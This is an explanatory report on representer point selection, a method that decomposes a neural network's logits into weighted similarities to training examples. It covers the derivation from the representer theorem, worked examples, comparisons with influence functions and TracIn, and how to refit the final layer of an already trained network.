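# Representer Point Selection: Explaining a Neural Network's Predictions by Weighted Similarity to Training Examples

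## What is a representer point explanation?

Representer point selection explains a neural network's output in terms of its training examples. It splits each output score for an input into a sum with one term per training example, and the examples with the largest positive and negative terms serve as the explanation. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), all at Carnegie Mellon University, introduced the method in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. The method belongs to the field of training data attribution and is still used there. For example, *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) includes it among the baselines for selecting useful training data.

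CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, with 50,000 pictures for training. A network trained on them gives a picture a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) includes a representer point explanation for a photograph of a cat that such a network classified correctly. It shows the five training pictures that raised the "cat" score most, which were mostly cats, and the five that lowered it most, which were mostly dogs.

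Yeh and colleagues show similar cases from Animals with Attributes, a collection of animal photographs. For a picture of three grizzly bears, the top positive examples were three similar-looking pictures from the same class. For a picture of a rhinoceros, the negative examples included elephants and zebras. The negative examples in these cases resemble the picture being explained but have a different label.

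A representer point explanation identifies the training examples that a score rests on. The more familiar explanations of image classifiers are heatmaps, which mark the pixels to which a score is most sensitive. For the cat, a heatmap might highlight the ears and whiskers. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, treat these as different kinds of explanation, because a heatmap shows which parts of the input matter, while the other kind shows which training examples influenced the prediction. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, objected that explaining a trained network's predictions in terms of the input doesn't explain where the model came from, so they traced predictions back to the training data. The difference matters in practice if the data is at fault, because a heatmap over a test photograph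 can't reveal a mislabelled photograph in the training set.

### Training, features and logits

A classifier learns from a *training set* of $n$ pairs $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$, where $x_i$ is a training example and $y_i$ is its label. A *test input* $x_t$ is any input whose prediction someone wants to explain, whether or not it comes from an official test set. The *loss* $L(x_i, y_i, \Theta)$ measures how badly the output of a network with parameters $\Theta$ fits the label for $x_i$. Training lowers the average loss by gradient descent. The *gradient* is the list of partial derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. It gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so gradient descent takes many small steps the opposite way.

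Yeh and colleagues divide the network into two parts. The first and usually much larger part is the *feature map*, which turns an input $x_i$ into a vector of numbers $f_i$, its *features*. It may be arbitrarily deep. It may also do nothing at all, in which case the features are the raw input and the whole network is a linear model. The second part is the *final linear layer*, a matrix $W$ with one row $w_j$ for each class $j$. Multiplying a row by the features gives the score of that class, its *logit*:

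$$z_j(x_t) = w_j^{\top} f_t$$

Logits, called "pre-activation predictions" in the 2018 paper, can be any real numbers. The *softmax* function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, $p_j = e^{z_j} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 become about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. Similarly, if a training picture of a horse lowers the cat and dog logits equally, it may appear in an explanation of the cat logit even though it has no effect on the choice between cat and dog.

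Two more terms concern the way training ends. An *L2 penalty* is an extra cost proportional to the squared size of some of the weights, and it discourages large weights. Practitioners commonly add one to keep a network from fitting its training set too closely. The representer method needs the penalty only on the final linear layer, so the quantity to minimise is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(x_i, y_i, \Theta) + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

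where $\lambda > 0$ sets the strength of the penalty. (Some later authors write $\lambda/2$ in place of $\lambda$, which makes their $\lambda$ twice as large for the same penalty.) A *stationary point* is a set of parameter values at which the gradient of this whole quantity is zero. The lowest possible value is a stationary point, but so are other places where the slope vanishes, and for a deep network nobody can usually tell whether training has found the lowest one.

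### The decomposition

The method compares a training example with a test input by taking the inner product of their feature vectors, which means multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. This *feature similarity*, $f_i^{\top} f_t$, is large and positive when the vectors point in nearly the same direction, zero when they are perpendicular, and negative when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. It also depends on the vectors' lengths, so a training example with an unusually long feature vector can be highly similar to many inputs.

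The central result of the 2018 paper is that a logit equals a sum over all training examples, in which each term is an importance weight times a feature similarity:

$$z_j(x_t) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij}\, f_i^{\top} f_t$$

The equation is exact if the network's parameters are at a stationary point of the penalised objective above. Training example $i$ has an *importance weight* $\alpha_{ij}$ for class $j$, which is the same for every test input; only the similarity changes. The product of the weight and the similarity is the *representer value*, the training example's contribution to the test input's logit for class $j$. It is large only if both factors are large, so a heavily weighted picture of a truck contributes little to the logit for a picture of a cat if their features are nearly perpendicular. A training example is *excitatory* for a given test input and class if its representer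 value is positive, and *inhibitory* if it is negative.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. The model is linear and takes two numbers, so the features are the input itself. The right answer is the sum of the two numbers. All training examples but one have the form $(x, 0)$, and the remaining one is $(0, c)$. For a prediction at $(0, t)$, the inner product of $(x, 0)$ and $(0, t)$ is zero, so every example of the first form has a representer value of zero whatever its weight. The entire prediction comes from $(0, c)$ and equals that example's weight times $ct$. With $c = 2$ and $t = 3$, the similarity is 6, and the prediction is near the correct answer, 3, if the weight is near one half. The 2025 paper then divides the credit among the coordinates of that training example, and all of it goes to the second. Representer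 point selection doesn't divide the credit within an example. If the examples are photographs, it credits each picture as a whole, and the viewer has to guess what in the picture mattered.

The sum also has many more terms than a typical figure shows. For a CIFAR-10 network, it runs over 50,000 training examples, but the figure shows only three to five from each end of the ranking by value. The equation doesn't guarantee that those few make up much of the logit.

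The term "representer value" has more than one meaning in the literature. The abstract of the 2018 paper uses it for the weights, while the paper's theorem uses it for the weight times the similarity. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) uses it only for the weight. *Unsupervised Object Localization with Representer Point Selection* (2023) follows the theorem and calls the weight "global sample importance". In this report, "representer value" always means the weight times the similarity.

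### Other ways to trace a prediction to training data

The most direct way to measure the effect of a training example is to remove it and retrain the model. The resulting change in a prediction, or in the loss on a test input, is called the *leave-one-out effect*. It is easy to interpret but takes too much computation to measure for every example. Hammoudeh and Lowd count $n + 1$ complete trainings for a training set of $n$ examples. Even then, the result is noisy for modern networks, because two trainings on identical data can give different predictions.

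*Influence functions*, which Koh and Liang brought from robust statistics to deep learning in 2017, estimate the leave-one-out effect without retraining. The estimated change in the test loss after removing example $i$ is $\frac{1}{n}\, g_t^{\top} H^{-1} g_i$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, $g_i$ and $g_t$ are the gradients of the loss at the training example and the test input, and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The inverse Hessian requires a lot of computation, and the derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex, with a single lowest point, which is not true of deep networks.

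*TracIn*, proposed in 2020 by Garima (usually cited as Pruthi) and colleagues, follows the course of training instead. It uses checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved at intervals during training. At each checkpoint it multiplies the inner product of the gradients $g_i$ and $g_t$ by the step size, then it sums the results over all the checkpoints. The total approximates how much the training steps on example $i$ lowered the loss on the test input. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) reports TracIn scores from the final checkpoint alone, a shortcut that Garima and colleagues had warned could give noisy results.

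An influence function estimates what would change if the model were trained without a given example, while a representer value is the example's share of a score that the network actually produced. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), for instance, a positive influence score means that the model's confidence in its prediction should drop if the training example were removed. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) accordingly puts representer methods in a separate family, under decomposition. If an example supplies a tenth of a logit, removing it would not necessarily lower the logit by a tenth, because retraining would also change the other weights and the features.

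Representer values also differ from influence functions and TracIn in what their signs mean. Influence functions and TracIn usually refer to the loss, while representer values refer to a score. The two agree for a correctly classified input, because raising the score of the predicted class tends to lower the loss. But Garima and colleagues note that they can disagree for a misclassified input, where a training example that raises the score of the wrong class is excitatory for the prediction but increases the loss.

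### The claims of 2018

Yeh and colleagues intended the explanations mainly for experts, who would use them to find faults in a dataset or to train a model differently. They claimed two advantages over influence functions.

One claimed advantage of representer points is that inhibitory examples help explain why a network did *not* favour a class. The 2018 paper's main example is a set of antelopes that a network mistook for deer, where the inhibitory examples led the researchers to confusing labels in the training set. The claim is somewhat overstated, because influence functions also produce negative examples. The paper reports similar results from both methods on the grizzly bears, and Garima and colleagues got mostly dogs as negative examples for the CIFAR-10 cat from all three methods they compared. The rhinoceros is better evidence for the claim, because influence functions found nothing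 useful there, but it is only one photograph.

The other advantage was speed. Once the importance weights are known, a new test input requires only its features and $n$ inner products, whereas influence functions require a fresh calculation with the Hessian for each test input. Yeh and colleagues timed both on 50 randomly selected test inputs per dataset:

| Dataset | Representer values: one-time fit | Representer values: per test input | Influence functions: per test input |
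| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.09 s | 0.10 s | 267.08 s |
| Animals with Attributes | 12.41 s | 0.19 s | 172.71 s |

On CIFAR-10, representer points were more than 2,000 times faster than influence functions, although the time for influence functions varied widely between test inputs (the standard deviation was 248 seconds). That gap was measured in 2018 and may no longer hold, because Hammoudeh and Lowd describe a later algorithm that made influence functions three to four orders of magnitude faster. They still rate representer points as very fast, because most of the computation is a forward pass through the network.

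The one-time fit in the table affects more than computing time. Many networks have no L2 penalty on the final layer, or stopped training before reaching a stationary point, so the equation does not hold for them as it stands. Yeh and colleagues therefore train a new final layer to imitate the old one. Sui, Wu and Sanner (2021), in *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation*, call this a key drawback of the method because the modified network can make different predictions from the network the user wanted to understand.

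## How does the representer theorem give each training example a weight?

Decomposing a logit into representer values depends on an L2 penalty and a stationary point. The decomposition adapts a theorem about kernel methods, an older family of models, that George Kimeldorf and Grace Wahba first proved in 1971. The theorem's short proof shows why the training examples can be enough to write down the whole model.

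### The classical theorem

A *kernel* is a function $k(x, x')$ that measures how similar two inputs are and equals the inner product of their feature vectors, $k(x, x') = \phi(x)^{\top}\phi(x')$. For example, the square of the ordinary inner product is a kernel for inputs with two coordinates. The inputs $(1, 2)$ and $(3, 1)$ have an inner product of 5, so their similarity is 25. With the feature vector $\phi(a, b) = (a^2, \sqrt{2}\,ab, b^2)$, the inner product of their features is also $9 + 12 + 4 = 25$. Squaring the ordinary inner product gives this similarity without computing the features. Such shortcuts are useful because many popular kernels have feature vectors with infinitely many entries.

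A kernel method predicts with a function $h$, where $h(x)$ is the inner product of $\phi(x)$ with a weight vector. The functions that a given kernel allows form its *reproducing kernel Hilbert space*. We can build them by adding terms of the form $\beta\, k(z, x)$, where the centre $z$ may be any possible input. The size of a function, $\lVert h \rVert$, is the length of its weight vector. If the features have infinitely many entries, so does the weight vector, and a computer cannot search for it directly.

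Schölkopf, Herbrich and Smola (2001), in *A Generalized Representer Theorem*, proved that the search needs only finitely many numbers. Suppose that training looks for the function $h$ that minimises

$$c\big(h(x_1), \dots, h(x_n)\big) + g(\lVert h \rVert)$$

The cost $c$ may be anything that depends on $h$ only through its values at the training examples (it may use their labels as well), and $g$ may be any strictly increasing function. Then every minimiser has the form

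$$h(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\, k(x_i, x)$$

for some real coefficients $a_1, \dots, a_n$. Of all the possible centres, the minimiser uses only the training examples, with one coefficient for each.

For the proof, write $h$ as a weighted sum of the training examples' feature vectors plus a remainder $v$ that is orthogonal to all of them:

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\, \phi(x_i) + v, \qquad v^{\top}\phi(x_j) = 0 \ \text{ for every } j$$

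The prediction for training example $j$ is the inner product of $h$ with $\phi(x_j)$. The remainder $v$ contributes nothing to this inner product, so the value of $c$ is the same with or without it. A nonzero $v$ does increase the penalty, because by Pythagoras' theorem the squared length of $h$ is the squared length of the sum plus $\lVert v \rVert^2$. Dropping a nonzero $v$ therefore lowers the objective, so a minimiser must have $v = 0$.

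In the earlier example of a linear model that adds two numbers, every training example except $(0, c)$ had zero as its second number. Without that example, the weight on the second number would not have affected any training prediction. A nonzero weight would only have increased the penalty, so the best value would have been zero.

Kimeldorf and Wahba's version covered the penalty $\lambda \lVert h \rVert^2$ combined with either the mean squared error or a requirement that outputs match given values exactly. By 2001 other statisticians had extended it to further losses. Schölkopf and colleagues allowed any strictly increasing penalty and almost any loss, including losses that combine the errors on several examples. They explain that the penalty has to increase strictly because, if $g$ were flat over some range, a minimiser could include an orthogonal part without increasing the objective,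 although another minimiser without one would always exist.

The theorem guarantees that the coefficients exist but gives no formula for them. A kernel method finds them by substituting the sum into the objective and searching for the $n$ coefficients numerically. This lets one, as Schölkopf and colleagues put it, "recklessly carry out algorithms in infinite dimensional spaces". They valued the sum as an aid to computation, but Yeh and colleagues wanted to use it to explain predictions, so they needed to know each coefficient and what it measures.

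### What changes for a neural network

The classical theorem doesn't cover deep networks. A kernel method uses a kernel chosen before training, which fixes the space of functions. A deep network learns its features during training, so the similarity between two inputs can't be computed until training ends, and another run on the same data would give different similarities. The theorem also concerns minimisers of the training loss, and Yeh and colleagues point out that finding the global minimum for a deep network is difficult, if not impossible.

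Theorem 3.1 of the 2018 paper avoids both problems by applying only to the final linear layer, treated as a linear model on top of the trained network's features. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe the rest of the network as a fixed feature extractor that the analysis ignores.

A stationary point is then enough, by an argument adapted from the classical proof. Suppose row $w_j$ of the final layer had a nonzero component $v$ orthogonal to the features of every training example. Scaling $v$ down slightly would leave all the training logits unchanged and lower the penalty at a rate of $2\lambda \lVert v \rVert^2$. The objective would therefore have a nonzero slope at that point, so the point could not be stationary.

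Other researchers had already connected representer theorems with deep models. Bohn, Griebel and Rieger extended the theorem to compositions of kernels, and Michael Unser related deep networks to splines, which are smooth curves made of polynomial pieces. Yeh and colleagues concede that their theorem is "less illuminating from a non-parametric estimation standpoint" than this work and call their own problem much simpler. That seems right, because Theorem 3.1 is the condition for a penalised linear layer to have finished training, written out example by example. Sui and colleagues similarly describe it as the dual form of L2-regularised optimisation in the last layer. "Dual" means that the problem has one unknown per training example instead of one per feature. The theorem requires so little that it applies to nearly every classifier in use, since nearly all of them end in a matrix multiplication.

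### The derivation

Write $L_i$ for the loss on training example $i$ and $z_{ij} = w_j^{\top} f_i$ for its logit for class $j$. The objective is the average loss plus $\lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$. At a stationary point its gradient with respect to each row $w_j$ of the final layer is zero:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial w_j} + 2\lambda w_j = 0$$

The second term is the derivative of the penalty. Because the penalty is a square, its derivative is proportional to $w_j$ itself, so the equation can be solved for the row:

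$$w_j = -\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial w_j}$$

The loss on example $i$ depends on $w_j$ only through the logit $z_{ij}$. By the chain rule, its derivative with respect to the row is the derivative with respect to the logit times the derivative of the logit with respect to the row. The latter is simply $f_i$, because $z_{ij} = w_j^{\top} f_i$:

$$\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial w_j} = \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial z_{ij}}\, f_i$$

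Each example thus contributes its own feature vector times a single number, and that number is the importance weight:

$$w_j = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij} f_i, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = -\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\,\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial z_{ij}}$$

Taking the inner product of both sides with the features of a test input gives the decomposition:

$$z_j(x_t) = w_j^{\top} f_t = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij}\, f_i^{\top} f_t$$

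(Authors who write the penalty with $\lambda/2$, as Hammoudeh and Lowd do, get $1/(\lambda n)$ in place of $1/(2\lambda n)$.)

The importance weight is the rate at which the loss on example $i$ would fall as its logit for class $j$ rose, divided by $2\lambda n$. Yeh and colleagues interpret it as the example's "resistance" to shrinking the final layer's parameters. In each step of gradient descent, the penalty shrinks these parameters towards zero, while each imperfectly fitted example adds or subtracts a multiple of its features. At a stationary point, these changes cancel out.

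The formula can't replace training because it uses the derivatives at the end of training. The weights depend on the training logits, which depend on the layer, which is itself the weighted sum. But once the layer is trained, a single pass through the training set is enough to compute all the weights for every class.

The derivation uses only the final layer's gradient. The gradients for the earlier layers can have any value, so the theorem still holds if the feature map comes from a network trained on other data and never adjusted. This makes the theorem much easier to use, because bringing one linear layer to a stationary point is far easier than bringing a whole network to one. But Garima and colleagues find it unclear how the method could trace an example's influence through the lower layers, where a stationary point is harder to compute.

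The theorem holds at "any stationary point", but if the features are fixed and the loss is convex in the logits, as squared error and cross-entropy are, the penalised objective has only one stationary point in $W$, its minimum. Two researchers who fit a final layer to the same features and labels with the same $\lambda$ will therefore get the same importance weights, provided both train to convergence. The theorem still allows for poor solutions, but only in the features, which may come from a good or a bad stationary point of the whole network, or from no stationary point at all.

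### An example with three training examples

Take a linear model with one output, so that the class index can go, and let the loss be half the squared error, $L_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(y_i - z_i)^2$. Its derivative with respect to the output is $-(y_i - z_i)$, which makes the importance weight

$$\alpha_i = \frac{y_i - z_i}{2\lambda n}$$

Each training example's weight is the error that remains on it after training, divided by the constant $2\lambda n$. With three training examples and $\lambda = 1/6$, this constant is 1, so each weight equals the remaining error.

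Let the features be $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, with targets 1, −1 and 1. If the layer is $w = (a, b)$, the three predictions are $a$, $b$ and $a + b$. The condition that $w$ equals the sum of the errors times the features becomes two equations, one per coordinate:

$$a = (1 - a) + (1 - a - b), \qquad b = (-1 - b) + (1 - a - b)$$

The equations simplify to $3a + b = 2$ and $a + 3b = 0$, so the layer is $(0.75, -0.25)$. For a test input with features $(2, 1)$, the prediction is $2 \times 0.75 - 0.25 = 1.25$. The table shows how much each training example contributes to this prediction.

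| Features | Target | Prediction | Importance weight | Similarity to (2, 1) | Representer value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | −0.25 | −0.75 | 1 | −0.75 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |

The representer values add up to 1.25, as they should. The second example has the largest weight in absolute terms because the model fits it worst, but the third contributes most to this prediction because it is three times as similar to the test input as the second. For a test input with features $(0, 1)$, the weights stay the same but the similarities are 0, 1 and 1, so the representer values become 0, −0.75 and 0.5. The second example now contributes most, and the first, which the model fits best, contributes nothing.

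The penalty pulls all three predictions closer to zero than their targets. If the model fitted every example perfectly, all the errors would be zero, and so would all the weights and the layer itself. A layer of zeros can't fit these targets, so a penalised model always has some error on at least some of its training examples. The formula computes the layer from those errors. Other weights, such as 0.75, −0.25 and 0, would give the same layer.

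### Softmax and cross-entropy

Classifiers usually train with the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the softmax gives to the correct label. If $c$ is the label of example $i$, then

$$L_i = -\log p_{ic} = -z_{ic} + \log \sum_k e^{z_{ik}}$$

The derivative of the first term with respect to $z_{ij}$ is −1 if $j$ is the label and 0 otherwise. The derivative of the second is $e^{z_{ij}} / \sum_k e^{z_{ik}}$, which is the probability $p_{ij}$. With $y_{ij} = 1$ if $j$ is the label of example $i$ and $y_{ij} = 0$ if it isn't, the importance weight is

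$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{y_{ij} - p_{ij}}{2\lambda n}$$

Each weight is again the remaining error divided by a constant, $2\lambda n$. A training example with logits of 2, 1 and 0 has probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If its label is the first class, the errors are 0.33, −0.24 and −0.09. If its label is the third class, they are −0.67, −0.24 and 0.91. Yeh and colleagues used a regularization strength of $\lambda = 0.001$ for a CIFAR-10 network. With that value and 50,000 training examples, the constant is 100, so the weight for the example's own class is 0.0033 in the first case and 0.0091 in the second. Every weight lies between −0.01 and 0.01 because the errors lie between −1 and 1.

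A well-fitted example therefore has almost no weight. If the network gives an example's label a probability of 0.999, the example's weight for its own class is 1/500 of what it would be at a probability of 0.5. Suppose that a network gives 49,500 of its 50,000 training examples a probability of 0.999 for their own label and the other 500 a probability of 0.1, perhaps because somebody mislabelled them. Those 500 are one per cent of the training set, but they account for about 90 per cent of the total weight that examples have for their own classes. The most typical cats are usually the ones the network fits best, so they need a very high similarity to appear near the top of the explanation for a "cat" prediction, where people might expect to see them.

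The support vector machine, a kernel classifier that Schölkopf and colleagues list among the methods their theorem covers, is a more extreme case. Its loss for labels of 1 and −1 is $\max(0,\, 1 - y_i h(x_i))$, which is flat for examples on the correct side of the boundary with $y_i h(x_i) > 1$. The slope there is zero, so those examples get a weight of exactly zero, and the model depends only on the remaining ones, the *support vectors*. Cross-entropy has no flat region, so with softmax every training example keeps some weight, however small.

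Each example's weights also add up to zero across the classes, because both the $y_{ij}$ and the $p_{ij}$ add up to 1. Whatever a training example adds to the logit of its own class, it takes away from the other classes combined. This helps with the problem that an example may lower two logits equally and so have no effect on the choice between them. To see what a picture of a horse contributes to "cat" over "dog", subtract one weight from the other:

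$$\alpha_{i,\text{cat}} - \alpha_{i,\text{dog}} = \frac{p_{i,\text{dog}} - p_{i,\text{cat}}}{2\lambda n}$$

If the network gives the horse picture a slightly higher probability of being a dog than a cat, the picture counts in favour of "cat" over "dog" for any input with similar features. Someone who looked only at the cat logit would see the horse listed as an inhibitory example and might conclude the opposite.

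### The sign of a representer value

A softmax probability is always strictly between 0 and 1, so the numerator $y_{ij} - p_{ij}$ is positive if $j$ is the example's label and negative if it isn't. The sign of an importance weight therefore depends only on the label.

In many networks, a training example's label also determines the sign of its representer value for each logit. Image classifiers often apply a *ReLU*, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, shortly before the final linear layer. The features that reach that layer are then never negative, so the inner product of two feature vectors isn't either. A training picture labeled "cat" therefore can't be inhibitory for the cat logit, and a picture with any other label can't be excitatory for it.

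This weakens the 2018 paper's claim that inhibitory examples help explain why a network did not favour a class. If the features are non-negative, every elephant image in the training set lowers the antelope logit of every input or leaves it unchanged, so the sign of an example's contribution gives no information beyond its label. The ranking can still be informative, for example if the top-ranked elephant images also contain antelopes.

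This rule can fail in two ways. First, features that take both signs, as the final features of transformers usually do, can have a negative inner product. A picture of a dog is then excitatory for "cat" if its features point away from those of the test input, because being unlike a dog counts as evidence for a cat. Second, the layer may have been trained on targets other than plain labels, as when it is refitted to imitate an existing network. The original network's probabilities then replace the $y_{ij}$, and the weight's sign depends on whether the refitted probability is above or below the original one.

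With squared error, a training example's weight is instead positive when the model's prediction for it is below the target and negative when the prediction is above. In the three-point example, the third training example has a positive weight because the model predicts 0.5 and the target is 1.

### When the sum does not equal the logit

Madsen and colleagues note that the method could count as *intrinsic*, meaning that it explains only models built to suit it, because the theorem requires the last layer to meet certain conditions. The derivation lets us work out how large the error is when a model doesn't meet them.

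Suppose first that training stopped early and the gradient of the penalised objective for row $w_j$ is some vector $r_j$ and not zero. Solving for the row then gives $w_j = \sum_i \alpha_{ij} f_i + r_j / (2\lambda)$, and the logit becomes

$$z_j(x_t) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij}\, f_i^{\top} f_t + \frac{r_j^{\top} f_t}{2\lambda}$$

The last term is a part of the logit that can't be attributed to any training example. If training in the three-point example stops at $(0.7, -0.2)$ instead of $(0.75, -0.25)$, the errors are 0.3, −0.8 and 0.5. For the test input $(2, 1)$, the representer values are 0.6, −0.8 and 1.5, which add up to 1.3, but the model's prediction is 1.2. The leftover gradient contributes the remaining −0.1.

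That error is small, but $\lambda$ in the example is large. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the factor $1/(2\lambda)$ is 500. If the test input's feature vector has length 10, a leftover gradient of length 0.001 can change the sum by as much as 5, and an error of 5 in one logit changes the odds of its class by a factor of almost 150. A gradient of 0.001 is small enough for most purposes, and many practitioners would stop training there, but Yeh and colleagues say that the method needs a stationary point of high precision. After ordinary gradient descent, they therefore continue training the final layer with a solver that chooses its step sizes more carefully.

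Hammoudeh and Lowd expect poor estimates without this extra step, because a final layer is seldom at a stationary point when training ends. Training may have stopped early, or it may have minimised a slightly different objective from the one in the theorem. For example, training often uses randomly cropped or flipped copies of the images, whereas the sum runs over the originals. AdamW, a widely used optimiser, also shrinks the weights in a separate step, without the rescaling it applies to the gradient, so it converges to a different point from the one an L2 penalty would give.

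Anyone with access to the model can measure the error by adding up the representer values and comparing the total with the logit. The comparison has to cover several inputs because the error depends on each input's features. In the unfinished three-point model, an input with features $(1, 1)$ is orthogonal to the leftover gradient, so its representer values add up to exactly the model's prediction, 0.5, even though the sum is wrong for $(2, 1)$.

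A *bias* is a constant that the final layer adds to each logit, so that $z_j = w_j^{\top} f_t + b_j$. Most software includes one by default. If the penalty doesn't apply to the bias, the derivation for $w_j$ is unchanged, and the logit is the sum of the representer values plus $b_j$. In the classical theory, Schölkopf and colleagues likewise state a second theorem in which unpenalized functions, such as a constant offset, remain as separate terms next to the sum over training examples.

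The bias can be a large part of a logit. If one of two classes makes up 99 per cent of the training set and the features carry no information, the two biases differ by $\ln 99$, about 4.6, and the decomposition attributes none of this difference to the training examples. Penalising the bias along with the rest of the layer fixes this. It is equivalent to giving every input an extra feature that is always 1, so each similarity goes up by 1 and the bias becomes the sum of the importance weights, $b_j = \sum_i \alpha_{ij}$.

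The formula requires an L2 penalty, since $\lambda = 0$ would mean dividing by zero. In the first line of the derivation, the penalty's derivative, $2\lambda w_j$, is the only term in which the layer appears on its own. Without it, a stationary point requires only that the errors times the features add up to zero, which gives no expression for the layer. If the three-point model trains without a penalty, its layer is $(4/3, -2/3)$, with errors of $-1/3$, $-1/3$ and $1/3$. Multiplied by the features, these errors add up to $(0, 0)$, so no rescaling of them can produce the layer. For a classifier, there may be no stationary point. If a linear layer can separate the classes perfectly, the cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the weights grow and never reaches a minimum.

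Any smooth, strictly increasing function of $\lVert W \rVert$ with a non-zero slope at the trained layer could replace the penalty $\lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$. The examples' weights would still be proportional to the same errors, but with a different constant in front. A penalty on another norm, such as the sum of the absolute values, requires a new derivation. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Regularized High-dimensional Models* gives one that uses a different measure of similarity.

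## How are the weights computed for a model that is already trained?

Theorem 3.1 applies to networks trained to a stationary point with an L2 penalty on the final layer. Few of the networks that people want to explain meet both conditions. Developers usually stop training when accuracy on held-out data levels off, which can happen long before the gradient reaches zero. Garima and colleagues write that modern deep networks are "rarely, if ever, trained to even moderate-precision convergence".

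Yeh and colleagues give two ways around this. A developer who controls the training can include the penalty from the start, then finish training the final layer with a more precise solver. Someone with only the finished network can train a new final layer, the *refitted layer*, to match the old one's outputs, and decompose the new layer's logits instead.

### Including the penalty from the start

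If the model is trained with the L2 penalty from the start, the model being explained is the model in use. Its importance weights are the ones for labelled data, $(y_{ij} - p_{ij})/(2\lambda n)$. Yeh and colleagues see no drawback to this, because L2 penalties are common and, they say, don't sacrifice accuracy. A NeurIPS reviewer asked them to report the accuracy of such a model, at least on a small dataset, but the published paper doesn't compare accuracy with and without the penalty. Their claim about accuracy is plausible for a weak penalty, which barely changes the layer, but it may not hold for a strong one.

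Adding the penalty to a trained network and retraining all of it is riskier than refitting only the last layer. The retrained network may converge to a different stationary point and behave differently, and Yeh and colleagues point out that its representer points would then be useless for explaining the original network. Refitting avoids most of this risk because it keeps the features fixed and uses the original network's outputs as targets.

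### The refitting procedure

Write $p^{\text{old}}_{ij}$ for the probability that the original network gives class $j$ on training example $i$, and $p^{\text{new}}_{ij}$ for the probability under the refitted layer. For a softmax classifier, the refitted layer minimises

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j} p^{\text{old}}_{ij}\,\log p^{\text{new}}_{ij} + \lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$$

The first term is the cross-entropy between the old and new outputs. The whole procedure is as follows:

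1. Run every training example through the original network once, and store its features $f_i$ and its probabilities $p^{\text{old}}_{ij}$.
2. Copy the original final layer as the starting value of $W$.
3. Minimise the objective over $W$ alone, using all the training examples at every step, until the gradient is almost zero.
4. Compute the new probabilities and, from them, the importance weights $\alpha_{ij}$.
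5. For each test input, compute its features $f_t$ and the inner products $f_i^{\top} f_t$, multiply these by the weights for the class in question, and sort the results.

For the third step, Yeh and colleagues recommend line search or L-BFGS. A line search tries a large step first and shortens it until the objective falls by enough. L-BFGS also estimates the objective's curvature from recent gradients, so it can choose better step directions. Either method can get much closer to a stationary point than gradient descent on small random batches, because the randomness of the batches keeps moving the weights around the minimum. The starting point affects only how quickly the method converges, because the objective has a single minimum.

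Implementations differ in when they stop optimizing. DEEL's *Representer Point Selection*, the documentation of an open-source attribution library, describes a line search that runs for 100 passes through the data by default. A fixed number of passes doesn't guarantee a stationary point, so a user has to check the gradient separately. A reimplementation by the programmer Shiina18 does check it. It runs for up to 40,000 passes and stops early only if the loss has stopped improving and the smallest average gradient entry so far is below $10^{-6}$. With that code's default of $\lambda = 0.003$, a gradient of this size spread evenly over 512 features can shift the logit of a test input whose feature vector has norm 10 by at most about 0.04.

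Another reviewer worried that the method wouldn't apply to a black-box model whose loss function is unavailable. Refitting avoids this problem because it uses neither the original loss nor the training labels. But it needs the training inputs and each input's features, which a company that offers a model only through a web interface rarely provides.

### Suitable losses

Cross-entropy is the right loss for imitating softmax outputs, but the theorem also applies to a hidden layer if we treat the network up to that layer as a network of its own. The features are then the previous layer's outputs, and each row of the matrix belongs to one hidden unit. A hidden unit usually ends in a ReLU, so imitating it requires a different loss.

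Yeh and colleagues define which losses will do. Let $\sigma$ be the *activation function*, the function that a network applies to the layer's raw outputs, such as softmax or ReLU. A convex loss is *suitable* to $\sigma$ if every layer that minimises it, without the penalty, gives the same outputs as the original after $\sigma$. The raw outputs themselves may differ. For one ReLU unit with old raw output $z^{\text{old}}$ and new raw output $z$, their loss is

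$$L_{\text{ReLU}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\max(z, 0)\,z - \max(z^{\text{old}}, 0)\,z$$

If the old unit was active, for example with $z^{\text{old}} = 3$, the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}z^2 - 3z$ for positive $z$, which is lowest at $z = 3$. For negative $z$ the loss is $-3z$, which is positive. If the old unit was inactive, the loss is zero for every $z \le 0$ and positive otherwise. Any $z \le 0$ therefore minimizes it, and the choice doesn't matter because the ReLU turns all of these values into zero.

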